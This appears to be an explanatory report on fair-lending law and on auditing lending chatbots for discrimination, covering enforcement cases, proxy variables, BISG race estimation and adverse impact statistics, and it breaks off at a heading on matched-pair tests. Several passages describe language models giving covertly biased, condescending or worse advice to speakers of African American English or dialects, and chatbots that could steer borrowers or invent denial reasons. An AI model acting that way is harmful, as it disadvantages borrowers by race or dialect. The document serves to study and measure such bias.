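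The CFPB's *In the Matter of Ally Financial Inc.; and Ally Bank* (2013) covers more than 800,000 car loan contracts from a single year. It reports that Black borrowers paid about 0.29 percentage points more in markup than similar white borrowers, Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers 0.22 points more, and Hispanic borrowers 0.20 points more. Over the life of the loan, this cost the average Black borrower over $300 and the average borrower in the other two groups over $200. Ally neither admitted nor denied the findings. It paid $80 million to some 235,000 borrowers and a penalty of $18 million. The CFPB described the settlement as the government's largest over discrimination in car loans.

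The case depended on some debatable choices. The contracts did not record race, so the agencies estimated it from surnames and addresses. They also rejected extra explanatory variables that Ally proposed, saying Ally had not shown that these reflected legitimate business needs. A gap across the whole portfolio could also appear without any dealer treating its own customers unequally, if Black borrowers more often bought from dealers that charged everyone a high markup.

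That possibility has mattered more since July 2026. The CFPB made a disparate impact argument against Ally, blaming its policy of allowing and rewarding markups and saying that no business need justified the policy. The CFPB now says that ECOA does not cover disparate impact, and the Fair Housing Act does not cover car loans, so the CFPB would have to show that dealers charged people more because of race. In 2018, Congress voted down the CFPB's guidance on car lending but left ECOA unchanged.

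Mortgage lenders faced similar claims. Wells Fargo allegedly let brokers charge about 30,000 Black and Hispanic customers higher fees than white customers, at an average cost of hundreds of dollars each. SunTrust Mortgage paid $21 million in 2012 over markups and broker fees charged to at least 20,000 people. GFI Mortgage Bankers paid $3.5 million to about 600 people, an average of nearly $6,000 each.

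A lender's chatbot can repeat this conduct if it has discretion over price. For example, a system prompt might let it cut the rate by up to a quarter of a percentage point for customers who seem likely to go elsewhere. The model then has to predict which customers those are, and a customer's name or writing style may affect the prediction. A general assistant has no control over the price, but it can advise one borrower to get three quotes and bargain, and tell another that the offer looks reasonable. The second borrower then pays more, even though neither the lender nor the dealer has treated her differently.

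### Surnames as a stand-in for national origin

The CFPB's *In the Matter of Citibank, N.A.* (2023) found that from 2015 to 2021, Citibank staff reviewing applications for store credit cards looked for surnames ending in "-ian" or "-yan", especially on applications from around Glendale, California, where about 15% of Armenian Americans live. They believed Armenian applicants tended to run up charges and leave the country. They asked these applicants for more proof of income, blocked their accounts, or turned them down. Citibank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

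The Bureau had unusually direct evidence. Supervisors told staff not to discuss the practice in writing or on recorded phone lines, and the bank took action against employees who failed to spot and refuse such applicants. After refusing someone for a name ending in "yan", one employee messaged a colleague, "gimme some reasons I can use". A regression analysis comparing otherwise similar applicants confirmed that Citibank refused people with these surnames more often. According to the CFPB, Citibank paid a $24.5 million penalty and $1.4 million to the applicants. The Bureau ended the consent order early, in October 2025, after Citibank made the payments (CFPB, *Order Terminating the Consent Order*, 2025).

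Surname and address were deliberate proxies here, so this remains disparate treatment under the 2026 version of Regulation B. The proxy did not have to be accurate, and the surname rule, read literally, would also catch an Irish American named Ryan.

A language model given a whole application receives the applicant's surname and address. It might flag the file for extra checks without being told to, and, as in the "Lakisha" example, it would be unclear whether that was disparate treatment. In 2012, Bank of America settled a claim that it had required a doctor's letter from mortgage applicants who lived on disability insurance. It agreed to pay most of those affected between $1,000 and $5,000. A model that drafts requests for missing documents could make the same demand of many applicants. It could also invent reasons for a denial letter, as the Citibank colleague did.

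### Discouraging talk

Townstone Financial, a small Chicago mortgage company, advertised through a radio show and podcast on which its hosts discussed mortgages and took listeners' questions. The CFPB sued in 2020, alleging that remarks on the show would discourage Black people from applying. Legal Newsline quoted one remark in which the chief executive, Barry Sturner, called a Chicago supermarket "Jungle Jewel" and "a scary place". The Bureau also accused the company of employing too few Black loan officers and advertising too little to Black borrowers.

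A district court dismissed the case in 2023 because nobody had applied for a loan, but the appeals court revived it in its 2024 ruling on prospective applicants. Townstone then settled for $105,000. In 2025 the CFPB, under new leadership, disowned the suit as a case about "16 minutes of radio banter" and joined Townstone in asking the court to undo the settlement and return the money. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois refused in June 2025, in *Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection v. Townstone Financial, Inc. and Barry Sturner* (2025). The judge noted that both sides had settled voluntarily and that the lawsuit dated from President Trump's first term. Neither court decided whether the First Amendment protected the broadcasts.

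A lender's chatbot is more likely to disparage a neighbourhood indirectly than to insult it openly, because developers train models to avoid open slurs. Asked about buying in a mostly Black part of Chicago, a model might bring up crime and falling prices, but talk about schools when asked about a white suburb with similar crime and price figures. The Bureau found the Townstone remarks with software that searched hours of audio for key words. The same kind of search on chat logs would find a word like "jungle" but miss the difference in topics, which someone could find only by comparing the model's answers.

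### Neutral rules and underwriting by algorithm

Luther Burbank Savings, a California lender, had a minimum loan size like the one discussed earlier and would not make certain home loans below $400,000. The Justice Department alleged in 2012 that the policy had a disparate impact by race and national origin. The lender cut its minimum to $20,000 and agreed to invest $2 million in lending and outreach in mainly minority areas.

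Lending algorithms apply many rules at once, which makes it harder to find one that discriminates by proxy. The best-known complaint about such an algorithm concerned the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that the card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. The New York State Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. In its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), it found no unlawful discrimination against women and imposed no fine. Men and women with similar credit records had similar results. Spouses who share their money can still have very different credit records, for instance if one has always used the other's card, so a married couple is a poor matched pair for testing discrimination. The department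 did criticise the bank's customer service and its failure to explain decisions clearly.

Massachusetts had more success against Earnest, a student loan company that agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell. Earnest's model for refinancing loans had used the average default rate at the applicant's college. According to Campbell, this led to worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants, and Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest automatically rejected applicants who did not have at least a green card. Campbell also objected that the company had trained models on arbitrary past human decisions and that some of its denial letters gave inaccurate reasons.

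The college default rate reflects how an applicant's classmates repaid their loans, not whether she has paid her own bills. Graduates of historically Black colleges have less family wealth to fall back on, so more of them default, and the variable then counts against every graduate. The online lender Upstart had earlier accepted an outside monitor because of concern about the use of education data. A chatbot could reproduce the problem by asking a borrower where she studied and using the answer to adjust its estimate of her chances.

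### How a model can use race without seeing it

Suppose a lender trains a model on 2,000 past loans, half of them to group A and half to group B. The data do not record the group, but they do record whether the borrower had a prepaid phone or a phone contract. In group A 10% of borrowers defaulted, and in group B 20%. Within each group, the type of phone made no difference at all:

| | Group A | Group B | What the model sees |
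|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid phone | 20 of 200 defaulted (10%) | 160 of 800 defaulted (20%) | 180 of 1,000 defaulted (18%) |
| Phone contract | 80 of 800 defaulted (10%) | 40 of 200 defaulted (20%) | 120 of 1,000 defaulted (12%) |

The model is fitted only to the last column, so it estimates that a prepaid phone adds six percentage points to the risk of default. The phone would have no weight if the data included group membership, so all of its weight comes from predicting who belongs to group B. A lender that refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 15% will refuse every applicant with a prepaid phone, and so approve 80% of group A and 20% of group B. It also misjudges individuals in both groups, because it refuses people in group A whose risk is 10% and accepts people in group B whose risk is 20%.

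Now suppose that savings are the real cause. In either group, 5% of people with savings default and 25% of people without savings do, but 75% of group B have no savings, compared with 25% of group A. The overall default rates are still 20% for group B and 10% for group A. If the lender records savings, the phone no longer affects its decisions. With the same cut-off, it approves 75% of group A and 25% of group B. The gap is almost as wide as before, but it now reflects a cause of default, and only 5% of approved borrowers default, compared with 12% under the phone rule. The lender could defend the savings rule much more easily, although a complainant could still ask whether another rule would do as well with a smaller gap.

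Language models pick up proxies through associations between words learned from large amounts of text, rather than through a data column such as one for phones. A name or a turn of phrase can trigger these associations. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen and colleagues studied Llama 2 Chat, an open model, and read its estimate of a user's age, sex, education and social class from its internal activity during a chat. When they altered the estimate, the model's answers changed. They did not examine race, but nothing about the method suggests that race would be different.

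A proxy in a credit model has at least predicted defaults in some lender's data. But a language model's associations with a surname may reflect only how people have written about those who have it, so a lender that had to justify the resulting disparity might have no repayment data to cite.

### What studies of lenders found

Economists disagree about how much discrimination remains in US mortgage lending. The main studies measured different things.

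*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and Wallace, 2022) studied mortgage pricing. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that guarantee many US mortgages, charge lenders for default risk according to a fixed grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. Once a lender has paid that charge, it loses little if the borrower defaults, so two borrowers in the same cell of the grid should pay the same rate. Black and Hispanic borrowers paid more, and the paper estimates that this cost them over $450 million a year in total, including on loans with government insurance.

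In the published version of the study, online lenders had much the same pricing gaps as other lenders on loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guaranteed, and smaller gaps only on government-insured loans. The often-cited finding that online lenders discriminate 40% less than traditional ones comes from a 2019 draft, in which the gap was 0.079 percentage points for home purchases and 0.036 for refinancing. Algorithmic pricing can therefore charge some groups more even without face-to-face contact, perhaps because the algorithm has learned to identify borrowers who are unlikely to shop around.

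Borrowers with different interest rates may still pay the same overall price, however, because a borrower can pay an upfront fee, known as discount points, to get a lower rate. Bhutta and Hizmo, in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2021), had data on rates, points and fees for government-insured loans. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid higher rates but fewer points, and that the two differences roughly cancelled out. This is a serious objection to treating an entire rate gap as discrimination. Even so, borrowers need help choosing between points and a higher rate, and people now ask chatbots for that help.

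*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Ramadorai and Walther, 2022) compares two ways of predicting mortgage defaults, a traditional statistical model and a machine learning model called a random forest, using data on millions of US mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. The random forest was more accurate. It lowered estimated risk for roughly two-thirds of white and Asian borrowers but only about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers. In a simulated market, switching to the random forest widened the differences in interest rates between groups.

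The paper then examines two possible explanations. A flexible model might be inferring borrowers' race from other facts, as in the phone example, or it might simply be better at capturing how income, debt and credit scores combine to produce defaults. The paper attributes most of the change to the second explanation, so removing proxies would not have removed most of the disparity.

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) examines refusals using confidential data on applications from 2018 and 2019. The data include credit scores and the recommendations of the automated underwriting systems that most lenders use, which do not take race into account. Black and Hispanic applicants had lower credit scores and larger loans relative to the value of the home, and differences of this kind explained most of the gap in refusals. About one to two percentage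 points remained, and there were signs that risk factors missing from the data explained part of that too. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had found an unexplained gap of about eight points in a well-known study of the city's lenders in 1990.

These results are compatible because a lender can apply the same standard to every applicant and still charge some of them more. Underwriters may also have less freedom than they did in 1990 because software now makes the first recommendation, while brokers can still choose which price to quote.

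The finding on refusals comes from comparing people with the same risk factors. That is the right way to look for disparate treatment, but it does not test for disparate impact, which concerns the factors themselves. In the phone example, comparing only applicants with the same type of phone would show no gap between groups A and B, because the lender treats everyone with a prepaid phone alike. Credit scores and debts predict default far better than phones do, so the lenders in the study have a much stronger defence than the lender in the example. But the study cannot settle whether another set of criteria would have served them as well, and it does not cover people who never applied.

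### What can act as a proxy in a conversation

A lender can examine each field on an application form, but a conversation has no fixed fields, and people unintentionally reveal a lot about themselves. When the Houston borrower says that she is a home care worker, the model can infer that she is probably a woman, since most people in that job are. The table lists the main signals and why an operator can't simply remove each one.

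| Signal | How it reaches the model | Why it is hard to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Account profile, signature, uploaded payslip | Letters and documents need it, and an email address may repeat it |
| Place | Postcode, neighbourhood, a mention of a local school | House prices, taxes and local grants depend on it |
| Dialect | Grammar and vocabulary in the user's own messages | Rewriting the message may change its meaning |
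| Writing style | Spelling, length, formality, traces of another first language | It helps the model to pitch its answer at the right level |
| Remembered chats | Earlier questions about a pregnancy, a mosque or a pension | Users want the assistant to remember their circumstances |
| Linked accounts | Payments to a church, money sent abroad, disability benefit | The same transactions show income and spending |

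A surname or postcode may reveal little alone but more in combination, and Citibank's staff used the two together. Staab and colleagues, in *Beyond Memorization* (2023), gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for facts such as their location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The study tested what models can infer when asked, not whether they use those inferences when answering a question about mortgages. Still, it shows that deleting the user's name does not guarantee a neutral answer.

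Remembered chats are the hardest to audit because a tester who asks one question from a new account will see none of their effect, while the answer an ordinary user gets may draw on months of conversation. Memory also makes it hard to distinguish personal advice from stereotyping. If a user once mentioned being pregnant, a model that reminds her to budget for childcare may be helping her. But a loan officer who gave the same reminder to pregnant applicants and not to expectant fathers would raise legal concerns for the bank.

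### Dialect

The best-known evidence on dialect comes from Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and King, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They paired about 2,000 tweets in African American English with versions in Standard American English that meant the same. They then gave a model one version or the other, asked it to complete a sentence about its writer, and compared the probabilities of different adjectives. The prompts never mentioned race. They tested five models, from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-4.

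The models associated African American English with words such as "lazy" and "stupid". These associations were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded among Americans since the 1930s. When asked directly about Black people, the newer models gave much more favourable answers. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models polite, had improved the models' answers about race but not their associations with the dialect.

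The researchers also had the models decide imaginary criminal trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said. The models convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the speakers of Standard American English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. The researchers did not ask about loans. The differences in credit advice could well be smaller, because tweets are much more informal than most questions about mortgages, and people who speak a dialect at home may not use it when they write to a chatbot.

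All five models are now obsolete, and the experiment is best read as showing that a model can react to dialect while appearing neutral about race. Later studies found related problems using other methods. For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), Fleisig and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 messages in ten varieties of English and had native speakers rate the replies. Replies to varieties other than standard American and British English scored 15% worse for condescension and 25% worse for demeaning content. GPT-4's replies were friendlier than GPT-3.5's and showed better comprehension, but they also contained more stereotyping.

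Bui and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) that newer models also attached negative traits to people who wrote in German dialects. Telling the model that someone spoke a dialect produced more bias than the dialect itself did. Hofmann and colleagues found the opposite for race, with models giving politer answers when told the speaker's race than when they saw only the dialect. Developers may have trained their models to be careful about race and given less thought to dialect.

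Condescension may matter more in credit advice than the death penalty figures, since a model could recommend the same loan in either dialect and still reply condescendingly to one of the borrowers. A tester who tried to measure this by translating a borrower's question from African American English into standard English would have to keep all the borrower's financial details, so that the two prompts differed only in dialect.

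## Measuring outcomes across groups of users

One way to test a chatbot for disparate impact is to compare how often real users in each group received a good answer. Lenders already compare loan decisions this way. The tester chooses an outcome, works out which group each user belongs to, calculates the gap, checks whether chance could have produced it, and then estimates how much of it reflects legitimate differences between users. Almost every step before the calculation is harder for advice than for loan decisions, though the calculation itself is the same.

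### One gap, measured several ways

Suppose a bank offers a low-cost credit card and an expensive one, and its chatbot helps customers choose. In one month it suggests the low-cost card to 620 of 1,000 users in group A and 480 of 1,000 users in group B. (These and the other card figures below are invented.) The rates are 62% and 48%, a gap of 14 percentage points.

The adverse impact ratio is the protected group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the comparison group's rate. Here it is 48 ÷ 62, or 0.77, so users in group B get the better suggestion about three-quarters as often as users in the comparison group.

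To see whether chance could explain the gap, the tester assumes that both groups have the same underlying rate, which would be 1,100 out of 2,000, or 55%. Two samples of 1,000 would still differ by chance, and the standard error of that difference is √(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)), or about 2.2 points. The observed gap is 6.3 times the standard error, which gives a z-score of 6.3. Chance alone produces a z-score beyond 2 in either direction about one time in 20, and a z-score beyond 6.3 less than one time in a billion.

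That calculation treats the 2,000 answers as independent. If they came from 400 people who each asked five times, and each person tended to get similar answers, the sample would contain much less information. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same person, the z-score would fall to about 3.6.

Ratios work well for yes-or-no outcomes but less well for amounts. For amounts, a tester can use the standardised mean difference. This is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If the chatbot quotes an average first-year cost of $180 to group A and $210 to group B, and the standard deviation is $100, the standardised mean difference is 0.30. The same formula gives 0.28 for the card suggestions, so the two gaps are about the same size. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) notes that this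 measure has precedent in credit.

A z-score measures how sure a tester can be that a gap exists, and a ratio measures how big it is. With only 50 users in each group, 31 suggestions in one group and 24 in the other would give the same ratio of 0.77 but a z-score of 1.4, and chance could easily produce a gap like that. With 100,000 users in each group, rates of 62% and 61% would give a z-score of 4.6 and a ratio of 0.98. A large operator will find a statistically significant gap in almost anything it measures, so it needs another way to decide which gaps matter.

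### Where the four-fifths rule comes from

The chatbot's ratio of 0.77 falls just below the usual cut-off of 0.8, which comes from the four-fifths rule in employment law. Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), issued the rule in August 1978 in *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. If an employer selects people from one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest selection rate, the agencies will generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact.

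The four-fifths rule comes from US employment guidelines. No fair-lending statute contains it, although people often write as if one did. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (2026), for instance, attributes the rule to US fair-lending law and treats any ratio below 0.8 as disparate impact. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) correctly traces it to the employment guidelines.

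Even in employment, the rule was only a screen. In the text published by the EEOC (2024), a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms" or if the employer's actions discouraged applicants disproportionately. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers. The exception for discouraging applicants fits chatbots well, since they can talk people out of applying.

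The rule can also give misleading results when outcomes are very common or very rare. Suppose a chatbot tells 97% of group A and 90% of group B that they can apply. The ratio is 0.93, which passes easily, but the chatbot turns away 10% of group B and only 3% of group A. If 2% of one group and 1.5% of the other get a fee waived, the ratio is 0.75, which fails, even though the gap is only half a percentage point.

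Sampling error matters near the cut-off too. In the card example, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.71 to 0.84, so the tester can be practically certain that a gap exists but can't be sure that the true ratio is below 0.8.

A process with several stages can pass at each stage and fail overall. Suppose the chatbot encourages 80% of group A and 68% of group B to apply, a ratio of 0.85. Everyone it encourages applies, and nobody else does. The bank then approves 70% of applicants from group A and 62% from group B, a ratio of 0.89. Overall, 56% of group A and 42% of group B get a card, a ratio of 0.75, but a bank that tests only its applications would report 0.89. The employment guidelines start with the whole selection process for this reason.

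The rule's official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading" of employment discrimination law. The next month OPM, the agency that manages federal hiring, removed references to them from its regulations. The EEOC has moved to rescind the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, and the National Law Review reported that the EEOC projected final action in November 2026 in its agenda. The Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) notes in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, and employers can still face disparate impact claims.

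In credit, the adverse impact ratio threshold of 0.8 was only ever a borrowed convention, but it is still useful for describing the size of a gap. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, used it this way when testing how language models resolve complaints about financial companies. He reported the ratio next to the gap in percentage points, and treated the cut-offs as benchmarks of size that do not settle whether a disparity matters.

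### Estimating race from a name and an address

The card example assumed that the bank knew each user's group. US mortgage lenders must record applicants' race, but the law generally bars lenders from collecting it for other consumer credit. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) note in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that an exception lets lenders ask applicants to volunteer their race for compliance checks. Testers who lack this information usually estimate race by Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), the type of method that produced the contested estimates in the Ally case.

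BISG starts with the racial make-up of everyone in the census who has a given surname, and then adjusts it for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all races)

P(place | race) is the share of all people of that race who live in that place. Suppose the country has only two groups, 40 million Black people and 200 million white people, and that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black. A woman with that surname lives in a neighbourhood with 3,000 Black and 1,000 white residents, which is 0.0075% of all Black people and 0.0005% of all white people. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood percentages for each group gives 0.4 × 0.0075 = 0.003 and 0.6 × 0.0005 = 0.0003, so the probability that she is Black is 0.003 ÷ 0.0033, or 91%. If she lived in a neighbourhood with 200 Black and 3,800 white residents,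 the probability would be 15%.

The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. This assumption often fails because relatives who share a surname tend to live near one another. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) tries to correct for this by adding voter file data on where each surname is common. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), the census also often undercounts minorities, and its surname files omit many of their surnames because too few people have them.

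North Carolina's voter rolls include self-reported race, so researchers can check the estimates against it. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) used a version of the method that also uses first names, and gave each of about 1.85 million voters the most probable label. Of the 433,825 Black voters, it labelled 280,480 as Black and 140,072, almost a third, as white. It also labelled 82,036 white voters as Black, a small share of white voters but more than a fifth of everyone labelled Black.

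### How wrong labels change the gap

If labelling errors are unrelated to the chatbot's answers, they make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose group A in the card example is white and group B is Black, and the bank labels its customers with the error pattern from North Carolina. Leaving out other groups, about 77% of the customers labelled Black would be Black, as would about 11% of those labelled white. The bank would measure rates of about 51% for customers labelled Black and 60% for those labelled white. The gap would shrink from 14 points to 9, and the adverse impact ratio would rise from 0.77 to 0.85, so the chatbot would pass the four-fifths test only because of labelling errors.

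But the errors are usually related to the outcome, because both depend on where people live. Chen and colleagues give an example with two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The rich one has 70 people from the advantaged group and 30 from the disadvantaged group, and the lender approves them all. The poor one has the opposite mix, and the lender refuses them all. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. A tester who labels everyone by the majority group in their neighbourhood will compare 100% with 0% and report a gap of 100 points.

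Both effects appear in Xin and colleagues' results. They compared average car insurance prices for a standard driver in each voter's zip code, age group and sex. When they used self-reported race, Black voters faced prices $2.66 a month higher than white voters did. Random labeling errors would have reduced this gap to $1.71, but the estimated labels increased it to $3.42. Zip codes with a large Black population tended to have higher prices, and the method was more likely to label people who lived there as Black, whatever their race.

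Testers can avoid hard labels by using the probabilities as weights. The woman with the 91% probability would count as 0.91 of a Black customer and 0.09 of a white one. In the two-neighbourhood example, this recovers the true gap of 40 points. Chen and colleagues tried both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications, using only location as the proxy. Hard labels overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weights understated them. Requiring a probability above 90% before assigning a hard label left 63% of applicants without one and made the overstatement worse.

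*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) explains that, under realistic conditions, these biases persist as the sample grows, so neither method's estimate converges to the true gap. The errors can be large. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes a replacement for BISG, cites research on small-business lending in which these errors reduced measured approval gaps by as much as 43%.

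Weighting gives the right answer if race has no connection with the outcome among people with the same surname and address. A chatbot that responds to dialect can break this condition. If it gives Black users worse advice than white users with the same surnames and addresses, weighting will understate the difference. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proposes a correction that assumes surname has no connection with the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share other recorded traits. This assumption is plausible for an insurer that ignores names, but not for a language model that takes them as input. A tester therefore needs some knowledge of which signals affect the chatbot's advice before choosing how to measure the gap.

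BISG may not be available for a general assistant, which might know only a user's first name and city. The assistant's operator could have a model guess each user's race from the conversation, but that would be worse. If the guess relies on dialect, it will miss Black users who write in standard English, and the measured gap will be between dialects rather than races.

### Turning advice into outcomes

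Advice in free text has no ready-made outcomes like those in a loan file, so the tester needs a rule for extracting each one:

| Outcome | Possible rule | A reply that is hard to code |
|---|---|---|
| Product named | Record the first card that the reply recommends | It recommends a card backed by a deposit now and the low-cost card in a year |
| Cost quoted | Record the total cost in the first year, or "none given" | It gives the interest rate but leaves out the annual fee |
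| Apply or wait | Record "apply", "wait" or "no clear advice" | It tells the user that she could apply but might want to check her score first |

Small changes to these rules can change the result. If the tester counts any mention of the low-cost card, and the chatbot mentions it to nearly everyone as something to aim for, the 14-point gap may almost vanish. The tester should therefore set the rules before looking at results by group. Trying many rules also produces false alarms. If there is no real difference between groups and a tester checks 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level is about 64%.

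Missing answers can be outcomes too. Suppose the chatbot quotes a cost to 80% of group A and only 50% of group B. The average quoted cost could be the same for both groups, even though half of group B received no quote.

Large samples usually need a second model to do the coding, and its mistakes can shrink or widen the measured gap. If it miscodes one reply in ten at random, in both directions and for both groups, the 14-point gap shrinks to 11.2. If it misses one in ten suggestions of the low-cost card, but only in replies to group B, the gap grows to 18.8 points. Hiding the user's name and messages from the coding model reduces the risk of such bias, though the reply may repeat them. People can also code a sample of replies from each group by hand to check whether the model's error rate differs between groups.

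Choukhmane and colleagues measured how much random variation the coding adds. They sent each user's prompt to the model five times and coded every reply. The recommended share of savings to hold in stocks typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points across the five replies. When they coded one fixed reply five times, the standard deviation was 1.6 points, so most of the variation came from the advice. The coding could still be biased, because a coding model can make the same error every time.

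Asking the chatbot for figures directly avoids the need to code its prose answers, but it can change the advice. When Choukhmane and colleagues did this, and also gave the model full details of each person's finances, 19% of its recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, compared with 31% when it answered in prose.

### Private conversations

A bank can examine its own chatbot's logs, but conversations with a general assistant are private, and normally only its operator can study them on a large scale. Outside researchers could ask people to donate their chats, but those who agree may differ from those who don't, especially when the subject is debt.

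The alternative is to collect questions in a survey. Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to write prompts seeking financial advice, and separately recorded their sex, race, income and savings. Users rarely give such details when they ask for advice. About 83% of the prompts did not reveal the writer's sex, and race probably comes up even less often. A survey supplies the group labels that chat logs lack, so testers do not need to estimate race with BISG. But it captures only what people write when a researcher asks them to, and it leaves out follow-up questions and anything the assistant remembers from earlier chats.

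### When people don't follow the advice

Unlike an applicant who is refused a loan, a user who gets poor advice can ignore it. Choukhmane and colleagues therefore describe their results as the effect of following the advice, not of receiving it.

The gap in advice can be much larger than the gap in outcomes. Suppose that half of the users who hear about the low-cost card from the chatbot get it, and that 30% of the others get it on their own. Then 42.4% of group A and 39.6% of group B end up with the card. The gap between the groups is 14 points in advice but less than 3 points in card ownership, and the ratio of group B's ownership rate to group A's is 0.93.

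Now suppose that people in group B have less help from elsewhere, so that only 10% of those who don't hear about the card from the chatbot find it. The share of group B who end up with the card falls to 29.2%, and the ratio falls to 0.69, which is worse than the ratio for the advice itself. This is a realistic concern, because Gallup found that financially stressed Americans use AI more and professional advisers less. A lender can check what happened by linking chats to later applications, but the operator of a general assistant usually can't. Testers without such data have to estimate the harm from any gap in advice they find.

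### Which differences to control for

The two groups of card users may differ in ways that justify different advice. A regression-adjusted gap is the difference that remains after a statistical model has allowed for chosen factors, known as controls. With a single control, a table can do the same job. Suppose the bank knows which of its users have a credit score of at least 680:

| Credit score | Group A offered the low-cost card | Group B offered the low-cost card | Gap |
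|---|---|---|---|
| 680 or above | 518 of 700 (74%) | 340 of 500 (68%) | 6 points |
| Below 680 | 102 of 300 (34%) | 140 of 500 (28%) | 6 points |
| All users | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 14 points |

The adjusted gap is 6 points, and the other 8 points exist because more people in group A have high scores. The z-score falls from 6.3 to about 2.9, so chance is still an unlikely explanation. But the adverse impact ratio is now 0.92 in the higher band and 0.82 in the lower one, so the chatbot passes the four-fifths screen that it failed without the control.

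Whether to control for credit score depends on the claim. Comparing users with similar scores suits a claim of disparate treatment, as it did in the study of mortgage refusals. But if a disparate impact claim challenges an instruction to favour people with scores above 680, controlling for the score removes the effect that the complainant objects to. Whether a business need justifies the instruction should be argued separately, not assumed in the regression. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* compares approval rates within clusters of financially similar applicants and describes this as isolating discrimination from legitimate risk factors. This method can isolate unequal treatment of similar people, but it assumes that the financial criteria are justified.

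Controlling for location raises the same difficulty. In Xin and colleagues' insurance data, the gap for Black voters by self-reported race was $2.55 a month after controlling for age and sex. It fell to $1.74 after the researchers added each zip code's income, poverty and unemployment. An insurer might be able to show that these factors predict claims. But if a chatbot steers people in poor zip codes towards the expensive card, the same controls would hide part of that steering.

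Whether the chatbot had access to a fact also matters. Only 34% of the people in Choukhmane and colleagues' survey gave any dollar amount when describing their finances. If a user never disclosed her credit score and the chatbot could not look it up, the score cannot have directly influenced its suggestion of the expensive card, though it may be related to something she did mention, such as a missed payment. Controlling for an undisclosed score can show whether people with equal prospects got equal advice, but not why the chatbot gave that advice.

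Facts that the chatbot influenced make poor controls. If its first reply to a user in group B is discouraging, she may stop asking about the low-cost card and ask about cards for people with bad credit. A tester who compares only users who asked about the same card will mistake the effect of the discouragement for the user's own preference. The safest controls are facts from before the conversation or from the user's first message. First messages can still differ between groups for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, but paired tests can separate what users ask from how the chatbot replies.

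Writing style is the hardest case because a tester could easily mistake it for a neutral feature of the question. Priest dealt with this by sorting features of the complaints into categories before running the main test. He counted the evidence and the severity of the harm as relevant content; vocabulary, grammar and politeness as irrelevant delivery; and coherence and chronology as a middle category, relevant only to procedure. Rewriting the same complaints in the styles of people with more or less education and income produced small gaps in the remedies that GPT-4o-mini chose. Measured features of the text accounted for 79% to 96% of these gaps, and delivery was four to seven times as strongly associated with them as content was. A tester who had controlled for grammar and vocabulary would have removed most of the gap and might have concluded that the model treated everyone alike.

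Reasonable people will disagree about some controls, so testers should publish the unadjusted gap first and then show how it changes as they add each control. In the card example, a reader who thinks the 680 cut-off is justified can use the 6-point gap, and one who thinks the cut-off is the problem can use the 14-point gap.

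## How a matched-pair test works, with people and with prompts

In a matched-pair test, two people or two prompts present the same finances and ask the same question, but differ in race or another protected characteristic. If the answers favour one group more often than chance would explain, the characteristic or the signal of it is probably the cause. Real users differ in many ways, so testers can always argue about which differences to control for. Inventing the users avoids most of that argument. Housing researchers have run national tests with pairs of people since 1977, and much of what they learned also applies to chatbots.

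### Sending people in pairs

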